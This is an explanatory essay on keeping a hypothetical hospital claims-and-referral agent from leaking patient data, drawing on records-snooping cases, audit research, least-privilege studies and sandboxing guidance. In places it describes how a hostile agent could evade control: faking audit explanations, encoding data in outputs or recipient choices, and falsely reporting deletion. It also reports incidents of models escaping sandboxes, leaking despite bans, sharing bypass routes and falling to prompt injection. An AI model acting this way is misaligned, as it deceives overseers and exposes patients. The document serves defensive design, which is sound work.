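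The most recent of the three US settlements, which HHS (2025) announced in May 2025, began after a stranger contacted a woman who had been treated at a facility of BayCare, a Florida health system. The stranger had photographs of her printed medical records and a video of someone scrolling through them on a screen. Investigators traced the access to the login of a former non-clinical worker at an outside doctor's practice. The practice had access to BayCare's records because the two shared patients. HHS attributed the breach to a "malicious insider", but its announcement gives no motive.

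In *I v. Finland* (European Court of Human Rights, 2008), a hospital's access log was too limited to show who had opened a patient's record. The patient was a nurse with HIV who also worked at the hospital. Early in 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew her diagnosis. At that time, all staff could freely read the patient register. She later asked who had opened her record, but the system kept only the last five consultations, identified the department but not the person, and deleted this information once the file went back to the archive.

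The nurse sued in Finland and lost. The appeal court believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks, but found no firm evidence that anyone had read her file unlawfully, and ordered her to pay the other side's costs. In Strasbourg, the Finnish government argued that no hospital could check each request in advance, because staff often need records immediately. The judges held that this did not excuse the hospital, which had broken Finnish data-protection law. They also held that it was wrong to make the nurse prove a leak when the hospital's poor records had made proof impossible. They wrote that the law required protection that would "exclude any possibility of unauthorised access occurring in the first place", which is a stricter standard than keeping a good log.

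| Case | Patients | How it came to light | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yakima | 419 | The hospital reported it, February 2018 | $240,000 and two years of monitoring, 2023 |
| Montefiore | 12,517 | Police told the hospital, May 2015 | $4.75 million and two years of monitoring, 2023 |
| BayCare | One complainant | The patient complained, October 2018 | $800,000 and two years of monitoring, 2025 |
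| I v. Finland | One applicant | The patient's own suspicions, early 1992 | Violation of the right to private life; about €34,000, 2008 |

In at least three of the four cases, the police or the patient alerted the hospital. These cases probably make hospitals look worse at detection than they are, because a regulator has less reason to pursue a hospital that catches a snooper the same evening. But they also show that a large theft can go unnoticed for years in a system that holds some record of every step.

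### Curiosity and theft

A curious employee usually looks up a particular person, such as a colleague or a former partner, while a thief wants many people's records and may not care whose they are. The Yakima guards were curious. If anyone opened the Finnish nurse's file, that person was most likely curious too. The Montefiore clerk was a thief. The BayCare case fits neither type well, because someone seems to have picked out one woman and then used her records against her.

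A check that catches one type tends to miss the other. A daily limit on records might have stopped the clerk, but not a nurse who opens her neighbour's record once. A search for staff who read about their neighbours would find the nurse but not the clerk.

It is harder to say whether curiosity or theft is more common. Yeng and colleagues cite a Verizon report in which insiders caused more than half of healthcare breaches and about 83% of the culprits wanted money. Breach reports probably overstate the share of theft, however, because stolen data tends to turn up somewhere, while an employee who looks at records out of curiosity and tells nobody leaves only a log entry.

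### How hospitals audit the log

Many hospitals search their logs with fixed rules. One rule flags employees who open the record of a likely relative, such as someone with the same surname or address. Another flags staff who open a co-worker's record, and some hospitals monitor celebrities' records. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018), which analysed 8 million accesses from a single week, notes that such rules seem logical but that little research had tested whether they work.

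Rules of this kind list suspicious reasons for opening a record, whereas Fabbri and LeFevre looked for legitimate ones. Their method, explanation-based auditing, uses software to search the hospital's database for a link between the patient and the employee who opened the record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why he read her record. An appointment with another doctor explains it only if the database also connects that doctor to Dr Dave, for instance because they work in the same department. Auditors can then concentrate on the accesses for which the software finds no such link.

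Formally, an explanation is a path through the database that starts at the patient in the log entry, passes through tables such as appointments or medication orders, and ends at the employee in the same entry. One query can therefore test millions of entries for the same type of reason.

Fabbri and LeFevre tried this on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, which recorded about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. The share of accesses they could explain depended greatly on which ones they counted.

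| Accesses | Reasons that the software accepted | Share explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | An appointment, visit or document linking the patient to that employee, or an earlier access by the same employee | 90% |
| First access to a patient by each employee | An appointment, visit or document linking the two | 11% |
| First accesses on the seventh day | The above, plus lab, medication and radiology records and inferred work groups | About 73% |
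| All accesses on the seventh day | An appointment, visit, document or earlier access, plus inferred work groups | Over 94% |

The drop from 90% to 11% has two causes. Most entries in the log were repeat accesses, which the method counts as explained because the same person had opened the same record before. And hospitals book appointments under the doctor's name, so nothing in the database connects the patient to the nurse who assists. To fill that gap, the researchers grouped staff who tended to open the same patients' records. The groups looked realistic. One consisted of cancer centre staff, and another combined psychiatric staff with the medical students who were training there that week.

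An overall figure of 94% is less informative about catching snoopers than it seems. After a snooper opens a record once without a reason, the software counts all their later visits to it as explained, so the auditor has only one chance to notice. The inferred groups are also open to abuse, because the software builds them from the same log it audits. If guards regularly opened emergency patients' records, the software could start to treat them as part of the emergency team.

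The accuracy test was also easy. To see how often the method would excuse an improper access, Fabbri and LeFevre added fake log entries that paired employees and patients at random. More than 90% of the first accesses the method then explained were real. But snoopers look up people they know rather than random patients, and those people may well be patients of the same department.

Fabbri later formed a company, Maize Analytics, to sell the method. In *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses*, a summary for a 2017 workshop, the company advertised filtering out 95–99% of accesses. At Michigan's volume, filtering out even 99% would leave 45,000 a week to examine.

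### The email-warning trial

Detecting snooping is useful only if the hospital acts on it, and a very small response may be enough. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large academic medical centre between January and July 2018. Monitoring software flagged 444 employees who had opened the record of a patient they were not treating. On the night they were flagged, 219 of them received an email saying that the system had identified them as opening a record with no known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 were not contacted.

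During the trial, 4 of the 219 employees who received an email warning (2%) misused their access again, compared with 90 of the 225 who received no warning (40%). The unwarned group committed 326 further violations, 313 of which involved the same patient as before. This looks like curiosity about one person rather than theft, so the trial offers little evidence that an email would stop somebody who sells records.

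The report describes the trial as nonrandomised, yet states that the researchers randomly selected the employees who got the email. If they did, the comparison is much stronger than the label suggests. The statistical methods include a comparison of hospitals' unreimbursed Medicaid costs, which has nothing to do with this trial and presumably came from another paper. One co-author, Nick Culbertson, had an interest in the result because he was at Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

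Even so, a difference of 4 against 90 is hard to dismiss. A more serious concern is that the trial counted only violations the software detected. Some warned employees may have learned to view records in ways the software would miss, such as asking a colleague to open them.

The email probably worked because it told people they were being watched. The medical centre punished nobody during the trial, but staff had good reason to expect punishment, and the centre disciplined all the offenders afterwards.

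### Applying the lessons to an agent

Hospitals give staff broad access because emergencies cannot wait and teams keep changing. Neither reason applies to the hypothetical hospital's agent, which prepares claims and letters for cases that other software assigns to it. If the policy enforcer wrongly blocks access to a record, a claim goes out late. An urgent referral is an exception, but staff can take over that case.

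The agent therefore does not need a break-the-glass override, and giving it one would be a mistake. Rostad and Edsberg found that staff gave reasons too vague to audit. An agent could write a specific, plausible and false reason for every record it tries to open, without the hesitation a person may feel about signing an invented excuse.

#### Logs and explanations

Complete logs also work well for agents, provided that the database writes them and the agent cannot edit them. But if all the agent's copies share a login, the log may show only that "the agent" opened a record, much as the Finnish system identified only a department. Each entry should name the copy that opened the record and the case it was working on. The hospital also needs to keep the entries for years, since Montefiore had to reconstruct in 2015 what a clerk had done in 2013. When the hospital replaces the agent, it should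 cancel the old credentials, because someone used a former worker's login to get into BayCare's records.

Explanation-based auditing should work better on the agent than on staff. At Michigan, the software had to infer a nurse's reason for opening a record from scattered data. The agent's only valid reason is that the patient's case is currently assigned to it. The hospital can require this explanation for every read, and it doesn't need to accept inferred work groups or earlier visits to the same record as explanations. It can also check the assignment before the record opens, which hospitals hesitate to do with staff.

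An agent that knows about the audit might try to fake reasons for opening records. Fabbri and LeFevre accept a document that an employee has produced about a patient as a reason for opening that patient's record. The hospital's agent produces documents all day, so if it opened a record without permission and then filed a letter about the patient, the audit would accept the letter as the reason. The reason must therefore come from something the agent cannot write to, such as a case list that the booking system generates.

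The rules for catching staff who look up relatives and neighbours don't work on an agent, because it has no surname or home address to match. Monitoring access to prominent patients' records still makes sense, since even one politician's diagnosis may be worth leaking. The hospital could also deny the agent any access to those records.

#### Warnings and punishment

An agent may not fear dismissal the way staff do. The warning might also not reach it, since a copy working on a new case may start with an empty context. The hospital could put a warning in the agent's standing instructions, but the evidence is not encouraging. In Anthropic's 2025 espionage experiment, Claude Opus 4 leaked in most runs despite an explicit ban on disclosure. The ban was given in advance and did not tell the model it had been caught, so the result is only a rough guide to what a warning would do. Escalation channels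 may suit agents better because they do not depend on fear.

Warning an agent that is trying to leak data could make things worse. An employee who learns that the hospital noticed her is likely to stop, but an agent could use the warning to work out which method the hospital can detect and switch to another. It would be safer to suspend the agent without explanation and investigate. Suspension can also stop every copy at once, whereas Yakima had to deal with 23 guards separately. But if the hospital then restarts the same model with the same instructions, it brings back the same risk.

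#### Leaks that leave no unexplained read

Auditing a log can reveal an improper read. The guards in Yakima committed their offence by opening the records, and the clerk at Montefiore had to open thousands of records that her work did not require. The hospital's agent can leak data without any improper read if it takes the data only from the records of its assigned cases. Each read then has a genuine explanation, so even a perfect audit of the log will find nothing.

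People can also leak information from records they had a valid reason to open, as a doctor who tells a reporter about a patient may do. HHS's *Resolution Agreements*, a list of the department's settlements, includes a $125,000 payment in 2018 by an allergy practice whose doctor had disclosed patient information to a reporter. But one doctor sees a limited number of patients. In 63 working days, the hospital's agent would open as many records as the Montefiore clerk stole from, assuming no patient came up twice, and each would have a valid case number beside it.

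## Limiting what the agent can read

An agent cannot leak a record it has never seen, so the hospital's first technical defence is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its current task needs. Hospitals apply this loosely to staff, but the agent's work is predictable enough for them to apply it strictly.

Most organisations are far from strict about permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Agents usually work through the access controls that organisations built for people and ordinary software. If the hospital gave its agent a billing clerk's login, the agent would probably get much more access than it needs.

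### The minimum-necessary rule

US law already contains a form of least privilege. When a hospital uses, discloses or requests health information, HIPAA requires it to make reasonable efforts to limit that information to "the minimum necessary to accomplish the intended purpose" (Bricker Graydon, *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*). HHS lets hospitals follow a standard protocol for routine disclosures, but they must assess non-routine ones individually.

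According to HHS, the rule does not apply when one healthcare provider discloses information to another for treatment. It still applies when a hospital uses information internally for treatment, although the hospital may adopt a policy that gives staff in certain roles access to entire records.

The treatment exception covers the agent's referral letter, because it goes to another doctor for treatment, but not the agent's reading of the record. It also doesn't cover the claim form, because that is about payment. Ohio State University lists a separate exception for disclosures that HIPAA's rules on standard transactions require, and this may cover a claim's compulsory fields.

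A hospital could comply with the rule and still let the agent read far more than it needs. HHS first published its explanation of the rule in 2002, when it had to consider only human readers.

### From tasks to fields

The hospital should start by listing the agent's tasks, and then have someone who knows the work list the fields that each task needs. The agent has two tasks, and the lists might look like this:

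| Part of the record | Claim form | Referral letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name and date of birth | Yes | Yes |
| Insurance number | Yes | No |
| Diagnosis and treatment at this visit | Yes | Yes |
| Medicines and allergies | No | Yes |
| Earlier history and test results | No | What the referring doctor selects |
| Notes from unrelated visits | No | Only if the referring doctor adds them |

A field-level view is a version of the record that contains only the listed fields. It should depend on the task as well as the patient. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of add-on skills for agents, points out that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. Here, the agent needs the insurance number for the claim but not for the letter. The hospital could use separate copies of the agent for the form and the letter, but it would then have to run the model twice for each case.

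A view can leave out a field and still reveal it through another, as when a list of HIV drugs discloses the diagnosis. Free text, which makes up much of a medical record, is also hard to filter. A doctor may describe a knee injury and a divorce in the same paragraph, and software can drop the whole note but can't reliably remove only the divorce.

Limiting the view mainly makes the letter less useful. If the view omits a patient's bad reaction to an anaesthetic ten years ago, the surgeon may not learn of it. To address this risk, the referring doctor selects the relevant history, as shown in the table. If that takes 30 seconds a letter, the hospital's doctors will together spend 100 minutes a day on it.

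### A credential for one case

The hospital then needs software that enforces the lists. A broker is a program that sits between the agent and the records database and decides which record opens. It is the part of the policy enforcer that handles reading, and it could work as follows:

1. A doctor finishes a visit, and the appointment book marks the case as ready for a claim and a letter.
2. The broker starts a fresh copy of the agent and creates a credential for that case. The credential specifies the permitted fields and an expiry time, and only the records database accepts it.
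3. The agent asks for the record for its current case. The request contains no patient number, because the broker looks that up in the appointment book.
4. The broker checks that the credential is valid and the case is still open. It then returns the permitted fields and logs the read.
5. When the agent hands over the form and the letter, the broker cancels the credential. If the agent never finishes, the credential expires anyway, perhaps after 30 minutes.

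The software around the model should hold the credential and keep it out of the model's context, so that the model cannot pass it to anyone.

This makes the agent somewhat less flexible. If the insurer queries a claim three weeks later, the credential will have expired and the billing office will have to reopen the case. The agent also can't handle a patient whom reception forgot to enter in the appointment book. Staff would have to deal with such cases by hand.

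#### What official guidance recommends

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend most of these measures. They advise organisations to replace long-lived passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is done, to have a central service approve or deny every request, and to forbid agents to change their own privileges. They also warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts up, because an attacker could then exploit a permission that should have expired. Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys.

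The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working on rules specifically for agents. It began in February with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk on next steps scheduled for 10 November. After the concept paper, NIST published two blog posts on the subject, the second of which was Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in late October.

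The hospital can narrow the agent's access before a standard is final. NIST notes that organisations can already issue narrow credentials that only one service will accept, but that moving to a modern authorisation system does not by itself remove overly broad access. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital credentials that programs present to one another. Anyone who steals the agent's token can read whatever the agent can, but if the token covers one patient for 30 minutes, the thief can read only that patient's records, and only until the token expires.

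### Why the agent must not justify its own requests

If the hospital lets the agent ask for other records by giving a reason, a broker that judges the reason is mostly judging how well the agent writes. For example, the agent might write that the patient's mother had the same heart condition and that her record would help the specialist. This could be true and useful, but, as with a break-the-glass override, the agent could write an equally plausible reason for opening any other record.

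The agent should not supply the facts that the broker checks. If it supplies its own case number, for example, it could give the number of a case it isn't assigned to.

An agent that cannot edit the appointment book may still be able to influence it indirectly. Suppose the agent puts the wrong patient's number in a letter to a specialist at the same hospital. A clerk might then book an appointment for that patient, and the broker would later open that patient's record. To prevent this, ordinary software should fill in the patient's identity on every letter.

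If the agent needs another record, the referring doctor should decide whether to allow access, because the doctor can look at the case directly rather than rely on the agent's account of it. This delays the letter, perhaps by a day.

#### Even well-meaning agents take too much

Experiments also show that agents cannot be relied on to limit themselves. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could do the job, three of which had more power than necessary. The first call to each of the weaker tools failed with a temporary error.

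Six of the 11 models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks while a weaker one was still untried. In the healthcare tasks, the rate ranged from 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.6% for the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B. Errors made this behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in 5 tasks, moved to one after trying one weaker tool in 13, and did so after trying two in 35.

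A broker that refuses requests will produce its own errors, so the hospital should make sure the agent cannot reach any more powerful tool, including one that searches the whole database. *FORTIS* (2026) found that models treat a request about several items as needing a broad tool, when they could use a narrow one repeatedly. The hospital's 200 cases a day are such a request, and the agent should handle them one by one.

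Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of needlessly powerful tools. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, such training raised a model's refusal rate from 22% to 86%, but its use of these tools also rose, from 50% to 61%.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a simpler remedy on the same tasks. They added a note to each tool's description stating its privilege level and a cost from 1 to 10. This cut premature use of powerful tools by up to half. When they also instructed the agents to use the least privilege, one model completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

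Parkinson and colleagues recommend using the notes alongside outside enforcement. The notes could backfire against a hostile agent, because an agent that wants more data can use them to find the tool that provides it.

### The price of tight limits

Limits can also stop an agent from doing its job. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for five defences that allow or block individual tool calls. They used 97 routine tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. At various points in each task, they checked whether each defence would allow calls that the task did not need. This is a good way to test defences against a hostile agent, because it measures what they would permit, not just what one agent happened to try.

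The researchers weighted each unneeded call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a simple read to 27 for an irreversible payment. The table shows the weighted share of unneeded calls that each defence allowed when the model Sonnet 5 made or informed the defence's decisions, and how much each defence changed the share of tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Unneeded access allowed | Change in tasks completed |
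| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission Assistant | 8% | −11 points |
| CaMeL | 9% | −22 points |
| Progent | 10% | None |
| AC4A | 11% | −35 points |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30% | −3 points |

The top four defences allow amounts of unneeded access that are too similar to rank, but they differ greatly in how much they reduce task completion. Progent and AC4A allowed about the same amount of unneeded access, yet AC4A lowered the task completion rate by 35 points, while Progent didn't lower it. With a smaller model making the decisions, AC4A lowered it by 46 points. A hospital therefore can't assume that a defence that prevents more tasks from being completed also provides more protection.

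Sharma and colleagues also tested two simple lists. A list of permitted tools allowed 36% of the unneeded access, while a list that also specified the exact details of each call allowed 0.2%. In the hospital, an agent permitted to use the record-reading tool could read 400,000 records, or only one if the list also specified the patient. The researchers wrote the second list from the known solutions to the tasks, which a real deployer would not have. Even so, it refused about 9% of the calls that a typical task required.

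All five defences use a model to write the policy or to judge each call, and repeated runs on identical input differed on roughly 2% to 9% of decisions. An agent that can repeat a request may eventually get a different decision. The hospital's agent has only two tasks, so staff can avoid this problem by writing exact rules by hand.

An agent with more varied work is harder to limit. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a coding agent whose task only required reading one project's list of issues. A credential limited to reading that project would have prevented an attack, but the user's next task required permission to change code. For such agents, somebody has to keep deciding how much access to add.

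### What an agent can collect by waiting

Case-by-case access greatly reduces what the hospital's agent can leak at once, but much less what it can leak over time.

| Access | One copy | All copies in a day | All copies in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted | 400,000 records | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| One case at a time | 1 | 200 | Up to 50,000 |

The yearly figure of 12.5% of all patients is correct only if no patient comes up twice. At that rate, the agent would read every record in eight years. If each patient who came up had four cases a year, the agent would see only 12,500 patients a year but would learn more about each.

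Least privilege therefore slows an agent that collects records over time, but does not stop it. The delay still helps if the hospital uses it to discover the leak. A leak discovered after ten working days could expose at most 2,000 patients instead of all 400,000.

The agent also can no longer choose whose records it sees. If it wants a certain politician's record, it has to wait until the politician has an appointment. If cases were spread evenly with no repeats, the chance of that in any year would be one in eight. But seriously ill people come up more often, and their records are often the most sensitive.

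### Replacing names with tokens

The hospital can also hide from the agent whose record it is reading. In tokenisation, software replaces identifying details such as the name, address and insurance number with meaningless stand-ins called tokens (unrelated to the access tokens used as credentials). The agent writes a letter about "Patient K7", and the software inserts the real name afterwards. Only that software can read the table that matches tokens to names.

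If software replaces patients' names with tokens, an agent that sends its notes to an outsider reveals a diagnosis without a name. The agent also has more difficulty leaking a specific fact about a politician, because it may not know that the politician is its current patient. The software should create new tokens for each case so that copies of the agent can't combine what they learn about one person.

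But tokenisation does not make a record anonymous. A birth date, postcode and sex together often identify one person, and a rare disease or a note that the patient is a government minister may do so too. The hospital can replace the birth date with an age and drop the postcode, but it can't remove the disease from a referral. Tokenisation also does not protect against the letter's legitimate recipient, whose copy contains the real name.

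The main drawback of hiding names is that the agent can no longer catch mistakes such as a test result that carries another patient's name. Ordinary software has to check for these before the names are hidden. Letters may also read awkwardly if the agent doesn't know which title or pronoun to use.

### Clearing memory between patients

Limiting the agent to one record at a time gives little protection unless its memory is cleared between cases. A single copy of the agent that handled every case could hold 200 patients' details by the end of the day and leak them all in one message. It could also copy one patient's diagnosis from a note in its memory into another patient's letter.

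The hospital should therefore run each case in a new, temporary environment and destroy it afterwards. The deletion must cover temporary files, unfinished drafts and stored search results as well as the official memory. The broker should do the deleting, since an agent trying to keep data could falsely claim to have deleted it. The hospital needs to keep only the access log, stored where the agent can't reach it. If an outside company hosts the model, the hospital also needs to know what that company keeps.

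Clearing the agent's memory makes it worse at its job because it can't learn from experience. Suppose an insurer starts rejecting claims that use an old treatment code. An agent that remembered the first few rejections would adapt, but a cleared agent would repeat the mistake in every affected case. Staff can fix this by adding the new rule to the agent's standing instructions. They should write the rule themselves, because a note the agent writes for later copies of itself could contain hidden patient data.

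### Answering questions about many patients

Some tasks involve many patients, such as counting how many of each department's claims were rejected last month or checking whether a new drug has shortened hospital stays. The agent can do these without reading any records. It can write a short program, which the hospital runs where the data is stored, on a machine with no internet connection, and the agent receives only the result.

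This works only if the hospital also limits what the agent's program can return. A hostile agent could write a program that returns the records themselves, or one that returns a 20-digit "total" whose digits encode a diagnosis. The software should accept only certain kinds of program, such as those that compute counts and averages. The drawback is that the agent can't see the records, so if one department writes its dates the wrong way round, the agent may produce a wrong answer without noticing.

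Even accurate counts can reveal a single patient's data. The agent could ask how many patients have HIV, then ask again, leaving out men born on 3 March 1961 who live in a certain village. If only one patient fits that description, the difference between the two counts shows whether he has HIV. A rule against reporting counts for small groups would not prevent this, since both counts are large.

#### Differential privacy

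Differential privacy, which computer scientists introduced in 2006, limits this kind of leak by adding random noise to each answer. Let M be the software that answers questions, and let D and D′ be two versions of the database that differ only in one patient's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one patient's record can make any answer at most 10.5% more likely. Someone who sees the answer therefore learns very little about that patient.

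One patient can change the true count by at most 1, so the software can meet the definition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the average error is 10, which hardly matters in a count of 2,400 rejected claims but makes a count of four patients with a rare disease useless.

The losses add up over repeated questions. Each answer can multiply the ratio of probabilities by e^ε, so k answers can multiply it by e^(kε). Under this rule, called basic composition, 100 queries at ε = 0.1 give a total ε of 10, which allows a ratio as large as 22,000 and offers almost no protection. A more precise result, advanced composition, gives a total of about 6.3 if the hospital tolerates a one-in-a-million slack in the guarantee, but that still allows a ratio of more than 500.

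The hospital therefore has to set a total budget and stop answering when the agent has used it up. All copies of the agent must share this budget, because 200 copies with separate budgets of 10 could use 2,000 in total.

Differential privacy can't help with the referral letter, because the letter has to depend on one patient's true record. Suppose the letter must state whether the patient is allergic to penicillin. The databases D and D′ could differ only in that fact, and differential privacy requires any given answer to be almost equally likely under both. At ε = 0.1, even the best possible method would be right only 52.5% of the time. At ε = 10, it would be wrong only about once in 22,000 letters, but the agent would then be almost certain whether the patient is allergic. For this task, the hospital has to show the agent the real information and control where the agent can send it.

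## Limiting where the agent can send data

Software can check a message's destination far more reliably than its content. It can check whether an address matches the approved one, but there is no comparable test for whether 300 words of prose reveal sensitive data. The hospital should therefore list every route by which data can leave the agent and remove those the work does not need. For each remaining route, it can fix the destination, restrict the content, or do both.

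### The agent's exits

| Exit | Treatment | In practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim form | Fix the destination and restrict the content | Software sends it to the patient's insurer and fills most fields from coded entries |
| Referral letter | Fix the destination | Software sends it to the specialist the doctor chose, without links or attachments |
| Web requests | Remove | The agent has no internet connection |
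| Search queries | Keep inside the hospital | The agent searches a local copy of drug and billing references |
| Logs | Fix the destination | The policy enforcer writes them to a store that only auditors can open |
| Error messages | Restrict the content | The agent's software reports a code from a fixed list |
| Shared files | Remove | Each case has a private folder, which the broker deletes afterwards |
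| Other agents | Remove | Copies cannot message each other, and the insurer's agent gets only the form |
| Staff who read the work | Limit the readers and the content | Only staff entitled to the information see it |

When a program crashes, it may send its supplier an error report that includes the text it was processing, which is an easy leak to overlook. Logs are harder to restrict because investigators need detail. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends recording each action, its destination and the enforcement decision, while minimising or redacting sensitive content.

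If an outside company hosts the model, data can also leave the hospital through that company. The hospital can prevent this only by running a model on its own machines.

### Network isolation

Network isolation means running the agent where its only connection to the outside is through a checkpoint it cannot alter. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes how this works for the commands that its coding agent, Claude Code, runs. The commands run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, sits outside the sandbox and passes on requests only to approved domains, such as a particular company's website. The same limits apply to any program a command starts, so the agent cannot escape them by writing a script.

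The sandbox must also protect files. Anthropic warns that an agent able to alter system files could use them to gain network access.

Some of Claude Code's default settings suit a programmer better than a hospital. If the sandbox fails to start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask the user for permission to run it outside. Administrators can turn off both behaviours, and a hospital should do so, since a late claim is better than an agent running commands outside the sandbox. The proxy checks only the name of the site a program asks for and does not decrypt the traffic, so Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach sites that are not on the list. It suggests a stricter proxy for users who need one.

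Isolation can also hide the agent from the hospital's own security software. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Companies found that their security tools could not monitor activity inside it, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not equivalent to live monitoring.

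An agent that has been told where to send data still needs to be isolated. OpenAI told one model to post its test results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model found a weakness in its sandbox and posted them to a public GitHub page instead (Benzinga, *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*). The sandbox failed too, so the hospital needs to keep testing and repairing its own.

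Experiments support enforcing the limit at the network level. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) found that checks on an agent's written answers missed most of the data leaving in network requests, while a list of allowed domains blocked that route. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) also note that strict lists of allowed connectors reduce exposure.

The hospital's list can be short because the agent only needs to reach the model, the broker that opens records, and an outbox where it leaves finished forms and letters. If the hospital runs the model itself, none of these connections leaves the building.

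### When an allowed destination is still an exit

A list of allowed destinations doesn't prevent leaks if the agent can upload data to one of them and an unauthorised person can read it there. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, whose list of allowed domains had to include Anthropic's own servers. A malicious file led Claude to upload a user's documents to the attacker's account on those servers. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the list.

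Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain is a "capability grant", because approving a site also approves every function it offers. It added a proxy that passes only requests carrying the current session's token and rejects those using another account's key. This narrows the permitted destination from any Anthropic account to a single one.

Agents have found such openings without an outsider's help. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions on a wiki that anyone could edit. Another opening was the internal software store that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board. The agents were meant to stay offline but reached the internet through the store, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

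The insurer's website that the hospital's agent uses might have a claims page, a general enquiry form and a document upload page. The enforcer should allow only the claims page, and only the fields that a claim needs. A shared calendar can also leak data, for example if the agent writes a diagnosis in an appointment note that the patient's employer can see.

A good test for any tool that writes something is who can see the result. Even a trusted app can let a malicious actor see what the agent writes. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the guide to a ChatGPT setting for people with sensitive data, uses this test to rank the risks of connected apps. It advises against write actions unless an administrator can confirm that a malicious actor will not see their effects.

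#### Reading the web also sends data

An agent can leak data by opening a web page, because the address it requests can contain information that the site's owner will see. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that limiting the agent to a list of reputable sites does not solve this, because many such sites redirect visitors elsewhere. A request can therefore start at an approved address and end at an attacker's. A very strict list also produces frequent warnings, which can train people to click through them.

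OpenAI lets its agents automatically open an address only if that exact address is already in an independent index of the public web. The index has no access to users' conversations, so an address in it is unlikely to contain their secrets. This also works fairly well against a hostile agent, because the agent can't leak a diagnosis, for example, by writing it into a new address. However, the agent can still choose which public page to open, and that choice could pass information to whoever runs the page.

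OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a further safeguard, in which software tries to detect when a request would pass on something the agent learned in the conversation. The software then either asks the user to confirm the request or blocks it. This safeguard is weaker against a hostile agent, which could disguise the information to avoid detection.

Lockdown Mode goes further and limits browsing to stored copies of pages. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. But pages may be missing or out of date. Similarly, a hospital that stores drug references locally could miss a safety warning issued that morning. A separate program should therefore update the references on a fixed schedule, without taking requests from the agent.

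### Binding the recipient to the case

Recipient binding means that the policy enforcer works out who should receive a document from the case itself, so the agent never chooses an address. For a referral letter, it could work like this:

1. At the end of the visit, the doctor chooses a specialist, and the booking system stores the choice with the case.
2. The agent leaves the text of the letter in the outbox. The outbox has no field for an address, a copy recipient or an attachment.
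3. The enforcer finds the specialist's address in the hospital's directory and adds the patient's identity from the case.
4. The enforcer checks that the case is open and that no letter has already gone out for it.
5. The enforcer sends the letter, records where it went, and closes the outbox for that case.

The claim form works the same way, except that the insurer's address comes from the patient's registration.

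Binding is much stricter than a list of approved recipients. If the hospital approved 500 clinics and let the agent pick, the agent could send a patient's history to any of them. Its choice of clinic could also carry a hidden message of about nine bits, since 2 to the power of 9 is 512. Binding removes both possibilities. It also prevents a false notice that a clinic has moved from redirecting the agent's letters, unless someone changes the directory because of it.

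The agent must therefore not be able to edit the directory, and staff should confirm a new address by calling the clinic on a number they already have. This will delay some referrals to new specialists. If the agent makes a mistake in a letter, the doctor will also have to reopen the case before a correction can go out.

OpenAI recommends enforcing limits as close as possible to the effect they control. Here, that means putting the check in the software that sends the letter. An agent could bypass a check in its own framework by finding another way to reach the mail server.

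OpenAI also suggests asking what is the worst an agent can do before someone else has to make an independent decision. Without binding, the hospital's agent could send whatever it has read to anyone, whereas binding limits it to sending one patient's details to that patient's own insurer and specialist. The agent can still include unnecessary facts in the text, or hide a message there that one of those recipients knows how to read.

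### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

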